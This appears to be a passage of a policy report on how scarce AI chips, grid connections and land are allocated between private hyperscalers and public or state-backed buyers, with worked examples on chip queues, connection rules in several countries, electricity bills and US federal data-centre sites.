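TSMC plans production from its customers' yearly forecasts. Maruccia writes that TSMC refused requests for extra output from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs. Even the largest buyers can't easily get more than they planned for, so they now commit earlier and for longer. *Broadcom sounds the alarm* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that many customers across the chip industry now sign agreements to reserve output, some for three to four years. SK hynix has contracts of up to five years with 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter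 earlier. These contracts include deposits to ensure that customers complete their purchases, as 이 (2026) reports for the South Korean news agency Newspim.

Nvidia does this on a far larger scale. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory deals. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Nvidia may also prepay suppliers so that they expand faster. Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips sit on, plans to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

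No ministry could match this for one data centre. But a ministry that buys from Nvidia benefits from Nvidia's reservations, so how soon it gets chips depends on how Nvidia ranks it against other customers. Nvidia does not publish a ranking, but it says it has become selective about neoclouds' projects and reviews their location, timing, financing and planned customers. UDN's *台積電法說會* (2026) reports that TSMC, further up the supply chain, has also sent teams to the United States to check whether data centres are under construction and have power.

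These checks put a state programme at a disadvantage if it orders chips early but has no grid connection. Under the November 2026 export rule, Nvidia also cannot ship to customers until they certify that they know who is allowed in their data centres. A buyer with its documents ready may therefore get chips before one that ordered earlier.

Price rations supply less than one might expect. Nvidia has absorbed higher component costs to honour the prices in existing orders, but plans to charge more in its next fiscal year. TSMC may charge premiums to customers who want more than their allocation, which could raise some of their costs by up to 25%. In both cases, committing early protects buyers from higher prices as well as delays.

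The server makers Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro have asked customers to pay 25% to 45% more, months after signing contracts with them, according to a Financial Times report that TechRadar summarises. The customers in that report are mostly trading firms, and most of them pay. A public body with an approved budget may not be able to. HPE has also cut the time its quotes are valid to 14 days and can change the price until the day of shipment, according to Compare the Cloud's *How UK Organisations Can Protect Themselves From the Memory and Chip Shortage*. Few public tenders can go from a quote to a signed contract in two weeks.

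### A late public order in numbers

Suppose a chipmaker delivers 100,000 chips a quarter. A hyperscaler has a standing order for 80,000 a quarter over two years, and smaller companies have contracts for another 15,000. A ministry then completes a tender for 30,000 chips. Only 5,000 chips a quarter are uncommitted, so the ministry receives its last chips in the sixth quarter.

Now suppose output rises to 110,000 a quarter from the third quarter. If nobody has reserved the increase, the ministry can buy all of it and finish in the fourth quarter. If the hyperscaler has reserved it, the ministry still waits until the sixth quarter. New factories therefore help late buyers only if early buyers haven't already reserved the extra output.

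The government could instead order the chipmaker to serve the ministry first. The ministry would then get all 30,000 chips in the first quarter. We assume that the hyperscaler gives up the 25,000 that were not spare and that the chipmaker replaces them at 5,000 a quarter.

| Rule | Ministry's last chips arrive | Effect on the hyperscaler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing orders first | Sixth quarter | None |
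| Standing orders first, with 10,000 unreserved extra chips from the third quarter | Fourth quarter | None |
| Ministry first | First quarter | 25,000 chips late, the last of them in the sixth quarter |

Giving one buyer priority moves the delay to the other without reducing it. The total is 75,000 "chip-quarters", counting each late chip once for every quarter it is late, whether the ministry or the hyperscaler waits. But the delay affects the two buyers very differently, because the late chips are five-sixths of the ministry's order and less than 4% of the 640,000 chips the hyperscaler is due over two years.

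Waiting can also leave the ministry with fewer chips. If its budget is fixed and the server maker raises the price by 25% before delivery, the ministry can afford only 24,000 chips instead of 30,000.

Real orders can differ even more in size. Amazon's 2 million GPUs over eight quarters average 250,000 a quarter, so the 27,000 chips in Humain's October order are about ten days of deliveries to Amazon. Putting one programme of that size first would hardly affect a hyperscaler, but prioritising the EU's gigafactories would, since their 700,000 chips equal more than eight months of Amazon's deliveries.

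### Rental prices and contract lengths in 2026

Rental prices measure scarcity more directly than order books, because customers can inflate a forecast without spending anything but have to pay the rent. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that by November, customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that the rate for the newer Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

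Both November figures come from Nvidia, which benefits if investors believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals. Still, Hopper is two generations old, and in a market with enough chips, the price of renting it should fall as better ones arrive.

Contracts have also become longer. CoreWeave's new three-year minimum is similar to the terms memory makers now ask of their customers, and probably has the same cause, since a company that has committed to years of purchases wants its customers to commit for years too. Longer contracts make it harder for a latecomer to find capacity, because less of it comes free each month.

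By contrast, the price of tokens, the units in which AI services meter the use of finished models, fell by nearly 60% between May and November. A ministry that only wants to use AI can therefore do so for less than before, but one that wants its own chips or a reserved cluster faces the full shortage.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the tight supply. Together they used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but their demand is growing faster than supply. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. It also rented an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

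In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their use every year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. Everyone else's share falls from 80% to 60%, but because the total would be more than 15 times as large, they would have nearly 12 times as much compute. On those assumptions, the two companies slow the growth of other users' compute but do not reduce it.

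### Evidence from public machines

There is little direct evidence that private demand has delayed, shrunk or raised the price of particular public machines, and most of it comes from universities. The best example is ICER, Michigan State University's research computing centre, which reports that CPU prices rose four- to five-fold in a year and GPU prices two- to three-fold. It attributes the increases to generative AI's demand for the same hardware. ICER still plans to buy a new cluster, but a smaller one than in earlier rounds.

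At those prices, a fixed budget would buy between a third and a half as many GPUs. ICER also had less to spend on hardware because the university had put money into other initiatives, so AI demand explains only part of the reduction. The GPU price increase ICER reports is much larger than the 20% to 30% that TechRadar gives for GPU servers. The two figures may cover different machines or start from different dates, and ICER's may not apply to other buyers.

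Other universities mostly report expecting supply problems. The University of Illinois' *IT Server and RAM Shortage* warns departments that AI demand will limit supplies and raise prices for at least a year, and tells them to be ready to order quickly. The University of British Columbia's research computing service, UBC ARC, has invited researchers affected by the shortage to ask for help. Neither notice identifies a machine that arrived late.

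Private companies have the same problem. An analyst quoted in Network World's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting* (2026) said firms that used to get equipment in 30 to 45 days now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. He heard this from companies with 1,000 servers and companies with 10,000. Being in the public sector is therefore probably less of a handicap in itself than being small and buying only every few years.

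Sales figures for scientific computing suggest a similar squeeze across many institutions. Spending rose 19.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the number of systems rose only 4.4%, according to Hyperion Research figures in HeadTopics' *HPC Market Sees 19.9% Spending Rise as Dell Surpasses HPE* (2026). The average system therefore cost about 15% more, partly because systems were larger. Scarcity and high prices keep most centres from buying the newest accelerators, and Hyperion's analysts think some centres are deliberately staying one or two generations behind. These figures include companies' own scientific machines, so they don't measure the public sector alone.

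Nvidia's product schedule may also matter. The company expects to release a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulations in 2028, about two years after the AI version. The chip could simply take that long to design, but until then laboratories will have to use chips built for a different purpose.

National laboratories and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, are much larger customers than a university, and Nvidia has kept announcing systems for public research. In its August report, Nvidia counted a record 35 new AI supercomputers in Europe, some of them for industry, in addition to the seven systems planned for Argonne and Los Alamos. Announcements do not show whether machines arrived on time or at the original price, so they are weak evidence that big public buyers have avoided the problem.

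There is even less evidence that public orders delay private ones. Scientific computing will have about 1.2 million GPUs by the end of 2026, according to HeadTopics, or 6% to 7% of the 18 million to 20 million in use worldwide. A research laboratory's order is therefore unlikely to delay a hyperscaler's.

Sovereign AI is a larger rival for chips. Nvidia's sovereign revenue tripled, PYMNTS reported, while its total data centre revenue grew by 110%. If the sovereign share of its AI sales was 15% in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it would now be roughly 21%. Some other customers must have received a smaller share than they otherwise would have. But the regional neoclouds that buy most of the chips counted as sovereign can rent them to private AI companies, so a "sovereign" purchase does not always take compute away from the private sector.

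Some state buyers are also held up by the need for US government approval. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips hours before Washington approved its purchase of 35,000 in November 2025.

### How governments try to move up the queue

A government can commit early to a large order over several years, as hyperscalers do. This is probably the most reliable way to secure chips, but it means promising money before the data centre exists and often before parliament has approved the later budgets. Governments have also tried diplomacy and law.

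The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make it easier for the gigafactory consortia to get hardware. El Derecho reports that the Commission presents the letters as part of the EU's recent trade deal with the United States. A letter of intent usually expresses willingness and does not reserve chips. All three companies also depend on others to manufacture their AI chips, so they can't promise memory or packaging they haven't secured.

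The timing may help Europe more than the letters do. Bids close on 30 December 2026, and the Commission plans to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. Most of the chips will probably be needed in 2028 or later, when TSMC's new plants should be running. Memory could still be short, given how much of it SK hynix has already sold. EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy access to the finished gigafactories. That gives the consortia a committed customer, one of the things Nvidia considers when deciding which neocloud projects to support.

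American law protects domestic buyers, but only against sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, ended the presumption that the US government would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. Officials now decide case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

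- no export will delay an existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times";
- production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users;
- exports to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers of the same product.

The delay condition covers all of an exporter's advanced chips, not just the model it wants to sell. But the rule doesn't define "normal lead times", which leaves the same gap as the GAIN AI Act's backlog test. The diversion condition mentions foundry capacity but not memory, which is probably the scarcer input. The delay condition should still apply, though, if a memory shortage holds up an American order.

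The introduction to the rule measures the 50% cap in units, while the binding text measures it in total processing performance. For a single model, the two give the same result. More importantly, the cap counts every shipment to American customers since the product went on sale, so an exporter that had sold a million H200s in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China even if American customers had stopped buying them, provided it met the other conditions.

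The rule now has little effect on the queue. In November Nvidia said it would stop shipping its licensed Hopper products to China, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*. Those sales were already so small that ending them frees little capacity for other buyers. The rule also never gave American buyers priority over European or Gulf ones.

Under the Defense Production Act, an American law from 1950, a company that receives a rated order for national defence must fill it before unrated orders if it can't meet both on time. A rated order to Nvidia could put a defence laboratory ahead of Amazon. The act would work less well further up the supply chain, because TSMC and SK hynix make most of the scarce parts in Taiwan and South Korea, outside its reach. The act's best-known use for AI was in 2023, when President Biden invoked it to make developers report on the training of their most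 powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Chinese authorities have reportedly intervened more directly. In November 2025, American press reports described officials helping to allocate the scarce output of SMIC, China's largest foundry, and giving Huawei priority. Those reports are a year old and relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, China has applied the "ministry first" rule to a private company it favours, at the expense of other Chinese chip designers. The government has also obstructed sales of Nvidia chips to promote domestic suppliers, which pushes more buyers towards the same limited foundry output.

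## Who gets a grid connection first?

Buyers who have secured chips still need electricity to run them, and how soon they get a grid connection has little to do with how soon Nvidia ships their chips. None of the main connection rules in Great Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands or the United States gives a data centre priority because a government owns it. Britain comes closest, with a planned fast track for data centres that ministers consider strategic, but private companies will probably build most of those. Gulf governments have little need for such a rule because they control both the utilities and the AI companies.

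### From application to energisation

A developer first tells the network company how many megawatts it wants, where and by when. For a high-voltage connection in Great Britain, the developer must also show that it holds enough rights over the land or has applied for development consent, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Engineers then model power flows with the new load, all existing users and the projects ahead in the queue, and look for lines or transformers that would overload. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern American states and Washington, DC, currently carries out three complete system impact studies, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). When a project drops out between studies, the results can change for those behind it.

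The developer next receives an offer with a connection date and a list of required works. Some of these, such as a substation and the line to it, serve only the developer's site. Others reinforce the wider shared network. A developer that accepts the offer usually has to provide financial security, so that it bears some of the cost if it withdraws after work has begun.

Construction tends to take longest. Developers have generally had to wait for the regulated network owner to design the equipment, buy the parts and build it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In October 2026 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed letting customers build the whole link from their site to the existing transmission network. Today they can broadly do so only within 2 km of that network. Developers and others in the industry expect the change to save one to two years and about 20% of the cost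 if the wider network needs no reinforcement, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Speeding Up UK Grid Connections* (2026). Many projects do need reinforcement, and their connection date would still depend on when the last upgrade deep in the network is finished.

The last step is energisation, when engineers test the connection and switch it on, which may happen in stages. The whole process can take up to eight years for a British data centre, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*. After eight years, a chip ordered at the time of application would be several generations old.

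### How speculative requests lengthen the wait

Contracted requests for new demand in Great Britain rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on reforming the queue. About 315 data centre projects account for around 73 GW of this, which is more than the country's peak demand of 45 GW. Building them all would cost around £693 billion, or 23% of a year's GDP, so developers will almost certainly not build most of them.

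Developers apply for grid connections because applying costs little more than a study, and land with planning permission and a connection is worth far more than land without them. Some developers apply for several sites in case one fails. Others plan to sell their sites, and need only one or a few buyers to make the whole portfolio profitable. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers converted at least 9 GW of requests for battery connections into requests for data centre connections.

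Speculative projects delay real ones because engineers have to plan as if every project ahead in the queue will connect. Suppose a substation has 500 MW to spare and two speculative projects have each reserved 250 MW. A hospital group that then applies for 20 MW will hear that the area needs a new substation, even though the two projects may never use any power.

The same problem affects forecasts. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new generating capacity, mainly to serve data centres. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it could need as little as 630 MW, because local utilities have lowered their forecasts of large new loads. Because these forecasts can fall this far in a few months, they are a poor basis for a 15-year commitment.

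Ofgem wants to make holding a place in the queue more expensive by requiring data centres above 40 MW to provide security of about £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get it back once they started drawing power, but lose it if they withdrew. A developer that accepted offers for ten 100 MW sites, sold one and dropped the rest would forfeit between £214 million and £641 million. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible user, had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and had the money and skills to finish.

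A government programme could easily name a credible user, since public bodies would use the compute. Providing the deposit may be harder, because a 300 MW state-backed site would need £71 million to £214 million in security, years before it opened and possibly before parliament had approved the building. The fee was still a proposal in late November, and Ofgem planned to decide on it by the end of 2026.

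### Four ways to order the queue

Grid operators traditionally served applicants in the order they applied. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but it rewards speculators who apply early. Great Britain has been moving to an approach that Weightmans' *Grid Connections And Grid Reform In The UK* (2026) describes as "first ready and needed", in which a project has to show progress to keep its place. A third option is to auction capacity, on which the British government has asked for views. Ofgem has noted concerns that auctions would favour the developers with the most money over the projects that are most ready or most useful to the system. Finally, a government can publish a list of priorities.

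Suppose a region has 1 GW of spare capacity and receives three requests: 600 MW for a private AI campus, 300 MW for a state-backed site, and 400 MW for new housing and local industry. The private developer's request came first and the state's came last. The state-backed site and the housing and industry projects have permits and funding, but the private campus has no customer yet. In an auction, the private developer would bid the most per megawatt and the housing developers the least. Under either version of public priority, the grid operator connects the favoured group first and everyone else in order of application.

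| Rule | Private campus | State-backed site | Housing and industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come | 600 MW | 0 | 400 MW |
| First ready | 300 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW |
| Highest bid | 600 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Public priority for strategic compute | 600 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Public priority for basic needs | 600 MW | 0 | 400 MW |

The requests exceed the capacity by 300 MW, so each rule decides which project comes last. The state site would lose most by coming last, because it would get nothing, while the private campus could still open its first half. Under different assumptions, "first ready" would also leave the state site with nothing, for example if the ministry were still waiting for its budget and the private developer had signed a customer.

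All three could connect if the campus took 300 MW on ordinary terms and another 300 MW on condition that it stopped using this extra power whenever the grid was full. If this happened for 100 hours a year, the campus would lose about 30 gigawatt-hours out of a possible 5,256, or 0.6%. This is why regulators are interested in flexible connections, although a developer's lenders will want a firm limit on how many hours a year the campus can be cut off from the extra power.

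### Great Britain: priority for "strategic" data centres

Under current rules, a generator in Great Britain must be "ready" and "needed" to get a firm place in the queue for the transmission network. A data centre only has to be ready, because the operator automatically treats new demand as needed. The reformed process doesn't yet cover demand on local distribution networks.

The government plans to change this. In March 2026 the energy department, DESNZ, proposed reserving scarce grid capacity for strategically important projects and giving them capacity that other projects release. It named AI Growth Zones as possible beneficiaries. In October, Andy Burnham's new government added conditions in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). To qualify for extra help, a strategic data centre must pass tests on energy costs, local benefits, environmental standards, jobs and security. The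 paper estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030.

The government has not yet defined "strategic". It aims to have the criteria ready for the application window in mid-2027, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). For now, the government has promised AI Growth Zones faster connections and has a service that helps delayed projects, but the zones have no established right to connect ahead of others. The government has designated five zones, each able to support data centres of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026).

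None of the five tests requires public ownership. The security test covers secure compute for the National Health Service and other public services, and the scoring system that DESNZ proposed in the spring gives extra weight to national security, according to Stephenson Harwood. A state-backed site could do well on both, but a private company that reserves capacity for hospitals could score on the same points. The plan therefore favours compute for public purposes, whoever owns it.

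The most contentious idea is to move connections from one developer to another. Under the Covenant, if the government saw a need to go further, it would help transfer data centres' existing contracts for pre-2030 connections to strategic projects. In a separate document published the same day, it said only that it was considering this, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Neither document explains whether the current holder could refuse or would be compensated. Lenders have financed some projects because the projects hold these contracts, so a compulsory transfer could make every other British connection look less secure.

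### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland relies more on conditions than on ranking applicants. In December 2025 it replaced its freeze on new connections with rules that require a large data centre to match the power it requests with generation or storage on site or nearby. After a transition period, the data centre must also cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. These conditions depend on the size of the load and don't exempt state-backed compute. In practice they favour whoever can pay for a power station as well as a data centre, usually a hyperscaler.

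In 2024 the Dutch regulator, ACM, allowed network companies in congested areas to serve some applicants ahead of their turn. Projects that relieve congestion come first, then security and emergency services such as the police and hospitals, then basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water. Data centres are not a priority group, so a public AI cluster would have to wait with the private ones unless it belonged to a body that qualified for another reason, such as defence.

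Both countries show how the EU's goal of more compute can conflict with national grid rules. Saari and Wu find that land, water, power and transmission limit the EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity more than money or chips do. An EU-approved gigafactory would still need a grid connection from a national operator, whose rules may require it to connect a housing estate first.

### The United States: regional rules and no preference for public owners

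In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. FERC chose a faster and narrower route. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to improve or defend their rules, according to Linklaters (2026). All six have filed proposals, which differ on cost, on when the operator can cut a user's supply, and on whether large users must bring their own power, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

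PJM has gone furthest in redesigning its queue. It proposes to study new loads and new power plants together in one year, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM says this should be twice as fast as the current process, with one full system impact study instead of three. But it doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027, so a data centre that applies today goes through the old process.

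An earlier PJM plan would have let large users connect without new generation to match their demand if they agreed to have their power cut before a grid emergency. FERC blocked it on 9 October because it judged that the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared to discriminate against large users, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC did approve a register of all sites that need 50 MW or more, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

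PJM therefore can't single out data centres to lose power before homes in an emergency. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power first, but wants state regulators to write that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority. The state's regulator has approved studying connection requests from eligible loads of 75 MW or more in batches instead of one at a time, which lets the grid operator divide capacity across the whole system. The first regular batch should open to applications in summer 2027.

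None of these rules gives priority to state-backed compute, and FERC would probably resist one that did. When PJM offered cooperatives and municipal utilities, which are often publicly owned, the chance to opt out of its emergency capacity purchase, FERC's preliminary view was that this might be unduly discriminatory. That case concerned costs rather than queue positions, but the legal principle is similar. A national laboratory may still connect sooner than a new private campus if it already has a large power supply on site.

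### The Gulf: one owner for the utility and the AI company

In Saudi Arabia, the Public Investment Fund owns most of Humain and about three-quarters of the Saudi Electricity Company. The Qatari state owns both QAI and the national utility, Kahramaa. A ministry in London has to change codes and licences to move a project forward, while a Gulf government can plan the power station, the grid line and the data centre as one investment.

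State ownership alone doesn't explain the difference. Britain's system operator, NESO, is also publicly owned, but it applies published rules under an independent regulator, and developers can challenge a decision that takes away their place in the queue. These procedures slow projects down but also protect other users. In the Gulf, outsiders can see that large campuses get power, but they can rarely tell who would otherwise have received it.

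When a Gulf state favours its own AI company for grid connections, private developers can benefit too, because American companies, including OpenAI, are due to use much of the new capacity. Those companies may therefore get a faster connection than they could in the United States.

### Building around the queue

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own power. xAI ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid capacity. PJM's new services for data centres next to power plants would support a mix of on-site and grid power. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a site that gets most of its power from its own plant could reserve less grid capacity, or accept interruptions, and so avoid some upgrades and years of construction.

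Britain plans stricter controls on on-site generation. Under the Covenant, "exceptionally strategic" data centres could get approval for temporary plants while they wait for a grid connection. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner finds the controls puzzling, because developers are already pursuing on-site power and it would free grid capacity for others. The firm suggests the government may fear that temporary plants will become permanent, or that developers will hold grid capacity they no longer need.

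Equipment is the main obstacle to this route. By late 2025 manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold most of their output for the next few years, and new buyers could expect delivery near the end of the decade. Large transformers commonly took two to four years to arrive. Small turbines and gas engines arrive sooner but usually produce costlier power. A developer also needs spare machines, because a 600 MW campus with exactly 600 MW of turbines would run short of power whenever one needed repair.

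As with chips, buyers who order turbines early and in bulk do best. A hyperscaler can reserve turbines before it has chosen a site and use them wherever it builds first. A public programme normally has one site and a budget tied to it, so a cancelled project could leave it with turbines it can't use. A ministry could ask a state-owned utility to order for it, which is easy in the Gulf and harder in countries where private companies own the power stations.

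AI companies can also buy a power company. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres. The deal gives Google projects and staff as well as electricity. Taking over an existing plant, though, adds nothing to the supply, and other users have to replace the power the plant no longer sells to them.

Batteries help with short peaks. A site that has to give up 300 MW for four hours needs 1,200 MWh of storage to keep all its chips running. Covering the same cut through a cold, windless week would take 42 times as much, so batteries can't replace a firm supply on their own. Backup generators can run for longer, and the US Department of Energy estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of them unused. In October 2026 the department authorised PJM to call on some of them as a last resort during a week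 when power supply was tight. But owners bought these generators for emergencies, and air-quality permits often limit how long they can run.

Public research computers may be better suited than commercial services to flexible connections. A climate simulation can often save its state and continue the next morning, and scientists are used to waiting for their jobs to run. A chatbot with paying customers is much harder to interrupt. But the Covenant's security test calls for strategic data centres to provide resilient compute for critical services, and a hospital system can't stop when the grid is full. A public programme would have to identify which work can pause, and probably pay for firm power only for the rest.

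### Who pays, and what happens to household bills

More data centres can lower other users' bills as well as raise them. HM Treasury expects new demand to spread the grid's fixed costs over more electricity, which would lower bills if upgrades are cheap enough. Suppose a region's network costs £1 billion a year and its users draw 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, so each kilowatt-hour (kWh) carries 10p of network costs. A data centre operator then requests another 2 TWh a year.

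| Case | Network cost per year | Electricity used | Cost per kWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the data centre | £1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0p |
| Upgrades cost £100 million a year | £1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2p |
| Upgrades cost £300 million a year | £1.3 billion | 12 TWh | 10.8p |
| Upgrades cost £300 million, but the data centre never opens | £1.3 billion | 10 TWh | 13.0p |

Other grid users gain as long as the data centre's upgrades cost less than £200 million a year. They lose most if the network company builds for a customer who never connects, which is the strongest reason for a commitment fee. Charging the data centre directly for its upgrades would also protect them. The result is the same whether the data centre is publicly or privately owned, unless taxpayers cover part of the cost.

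Besides network costs, customers pay for power plants to be available at times of peak demand, at a price PJM sets by auction. When data centres push up demand, the price rises for nearly all the capacity customers need, including the capacity they already needed. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. Its independent market monitor attributed roughly half the cost of three auctions held up to December 2025, about $23 billion, to existing and expected data centres.

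This is the best evidence that data centres have raised household bills, although businesses also pay part of the $23 billion. That sum includes the effect of data centres that utilities had only forecast. Utilities have since cut their forecasts, so households may be paying for some capacity that no data centre will use.

The July 2026 auction still fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's target, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM's emergency purchase would fill the gap with contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, buying the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 for each of the region's 67 million residents. The smaller purchase of 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year, or $2 each. FERC has accepted the price limit but suspended the plan until 28 February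 2027, partly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost between areas. One worry is that its method could miss large new loads already in the forecast, so areas with fewer data centres would pay too much.

Special contracts for large users are supposed to protect other customers, but Microsoft has complained to FERC that the agreements for data centres in Wisconsin fail to do so, according to Utility Dive (2026). Microsoft would be a customer under such an agreement, so it has a commercial interest in changing the terms.

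British data centres use about 2.5% of the country's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that this could quadruple by 2030. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) reports that some data centres in AI Growth Zones will get cheaper power, based on the savings the government expects when they locate where the grid has electricity it can't send elsewhere. The system operator pays wind farms in such places to switch off when the network can't carry their power, so a data centre that uses the surplus can save everyone money. The government has said that the discount should not add to other users' bills. That will be true only if the data centres use power mainly when there is a surplus, or if the savings on windy days are large enough to fund the discount on calm days too.

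## Who gets the sites?

A discount can attract a data centre to an area with spare electricity only if there is usable land nearby. Governments own a lot of land that might be suitable, and they have begun to release it, mostly to private developers. In China and the Gulf, state companies also take sites themselves.

### What a site needs

A large AI data centre needs a high-voltage line or substation with spare capacity, fibre-optic cables on more than one route, a way to cool the chips, and permission to build. It also needs some distance from homes, because its cooling fans make noise day and night. Many places meet one or two of these conditions, but remote land often has no strong power line, and land beside a big substation is often close to a town.

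Solving one problem at a site can make another worse. A closed loop uses little water because it recirculates the same supply, but the heat still has to leave the building. Dry coolers, which blow air over the pipes, generally need more electricity and more fans than evaporative cooling. A site with little water may therefore need a bigger power supply and, because fans are noisy, more distance from its neighbours.

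Power is usually the hardest condition to meet. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* estimated what it would cost to power a 1 GW data centre at 31 candidate sites, most of them on American federal land. Nearly every federal site lacked enough existing generating capacity. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as building the data centre, so a government that picks sites by acreage may choose poor ones.

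Many plots are still too small. The World Economic Forum puts the minimum for a single training facility at 200 acres, and the largest campuses need far more. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE planned 10 square miles for 5 GW, which is about 1,280 acres per gigawatt.

In November 2026 the US Army offered land at nine bases, and TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* lists eight parcels at three of those bases. Only two are larger than 200 acres. One, 358 acres at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, has no water mains, and the 69-kilovolt line that crosses it would typically carry less than 100 MW. The other, 500 acres at Tooele in Utah, is at a depot where contaminated groundwater restricts drilling.

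Old uranium enrichment plants are better candidates. Enrichment once took so much electricity that these plants had very strong grid connections. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) lists transmission, water pipes, fibre and land as advantages of the site at Paducah, Kentucky. But the site is contaminated, and the department expects the clean-up to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026).

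### Who gets American federal land

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites that could host AI data centres. Deals are now under way at several, including Savannah River, where the department's nuclear weapons agency has announced one (NNSA, 2026). The department has turned down proposals for two plots at Oak Ridge, at least for now, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The armed forces have separate programmes, and the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names the first two developers.

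| Site | Private partner | Planned size | Latest announced stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 GW | Lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data centre, NextEra for the power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations |
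| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | 245 acres | Proposals turned down |
| Nine Army bases | Open to bidders | Varies | Bids due 18 January 2027 |

Public ownership of the land has not made these projects especially quick. The Department of Energy asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025, chose the developers eight months later and expects them to finish building in 2031. In August 2026 Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants.

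Portsmouth has gone furthest. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure and a faster clean-up, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). It will also provide $40 million for surrounding communities. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy. The US government is the site's landlord and will also own the campus's 9.2 GW gas plant, which Japan is financing under a trade deal, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports.

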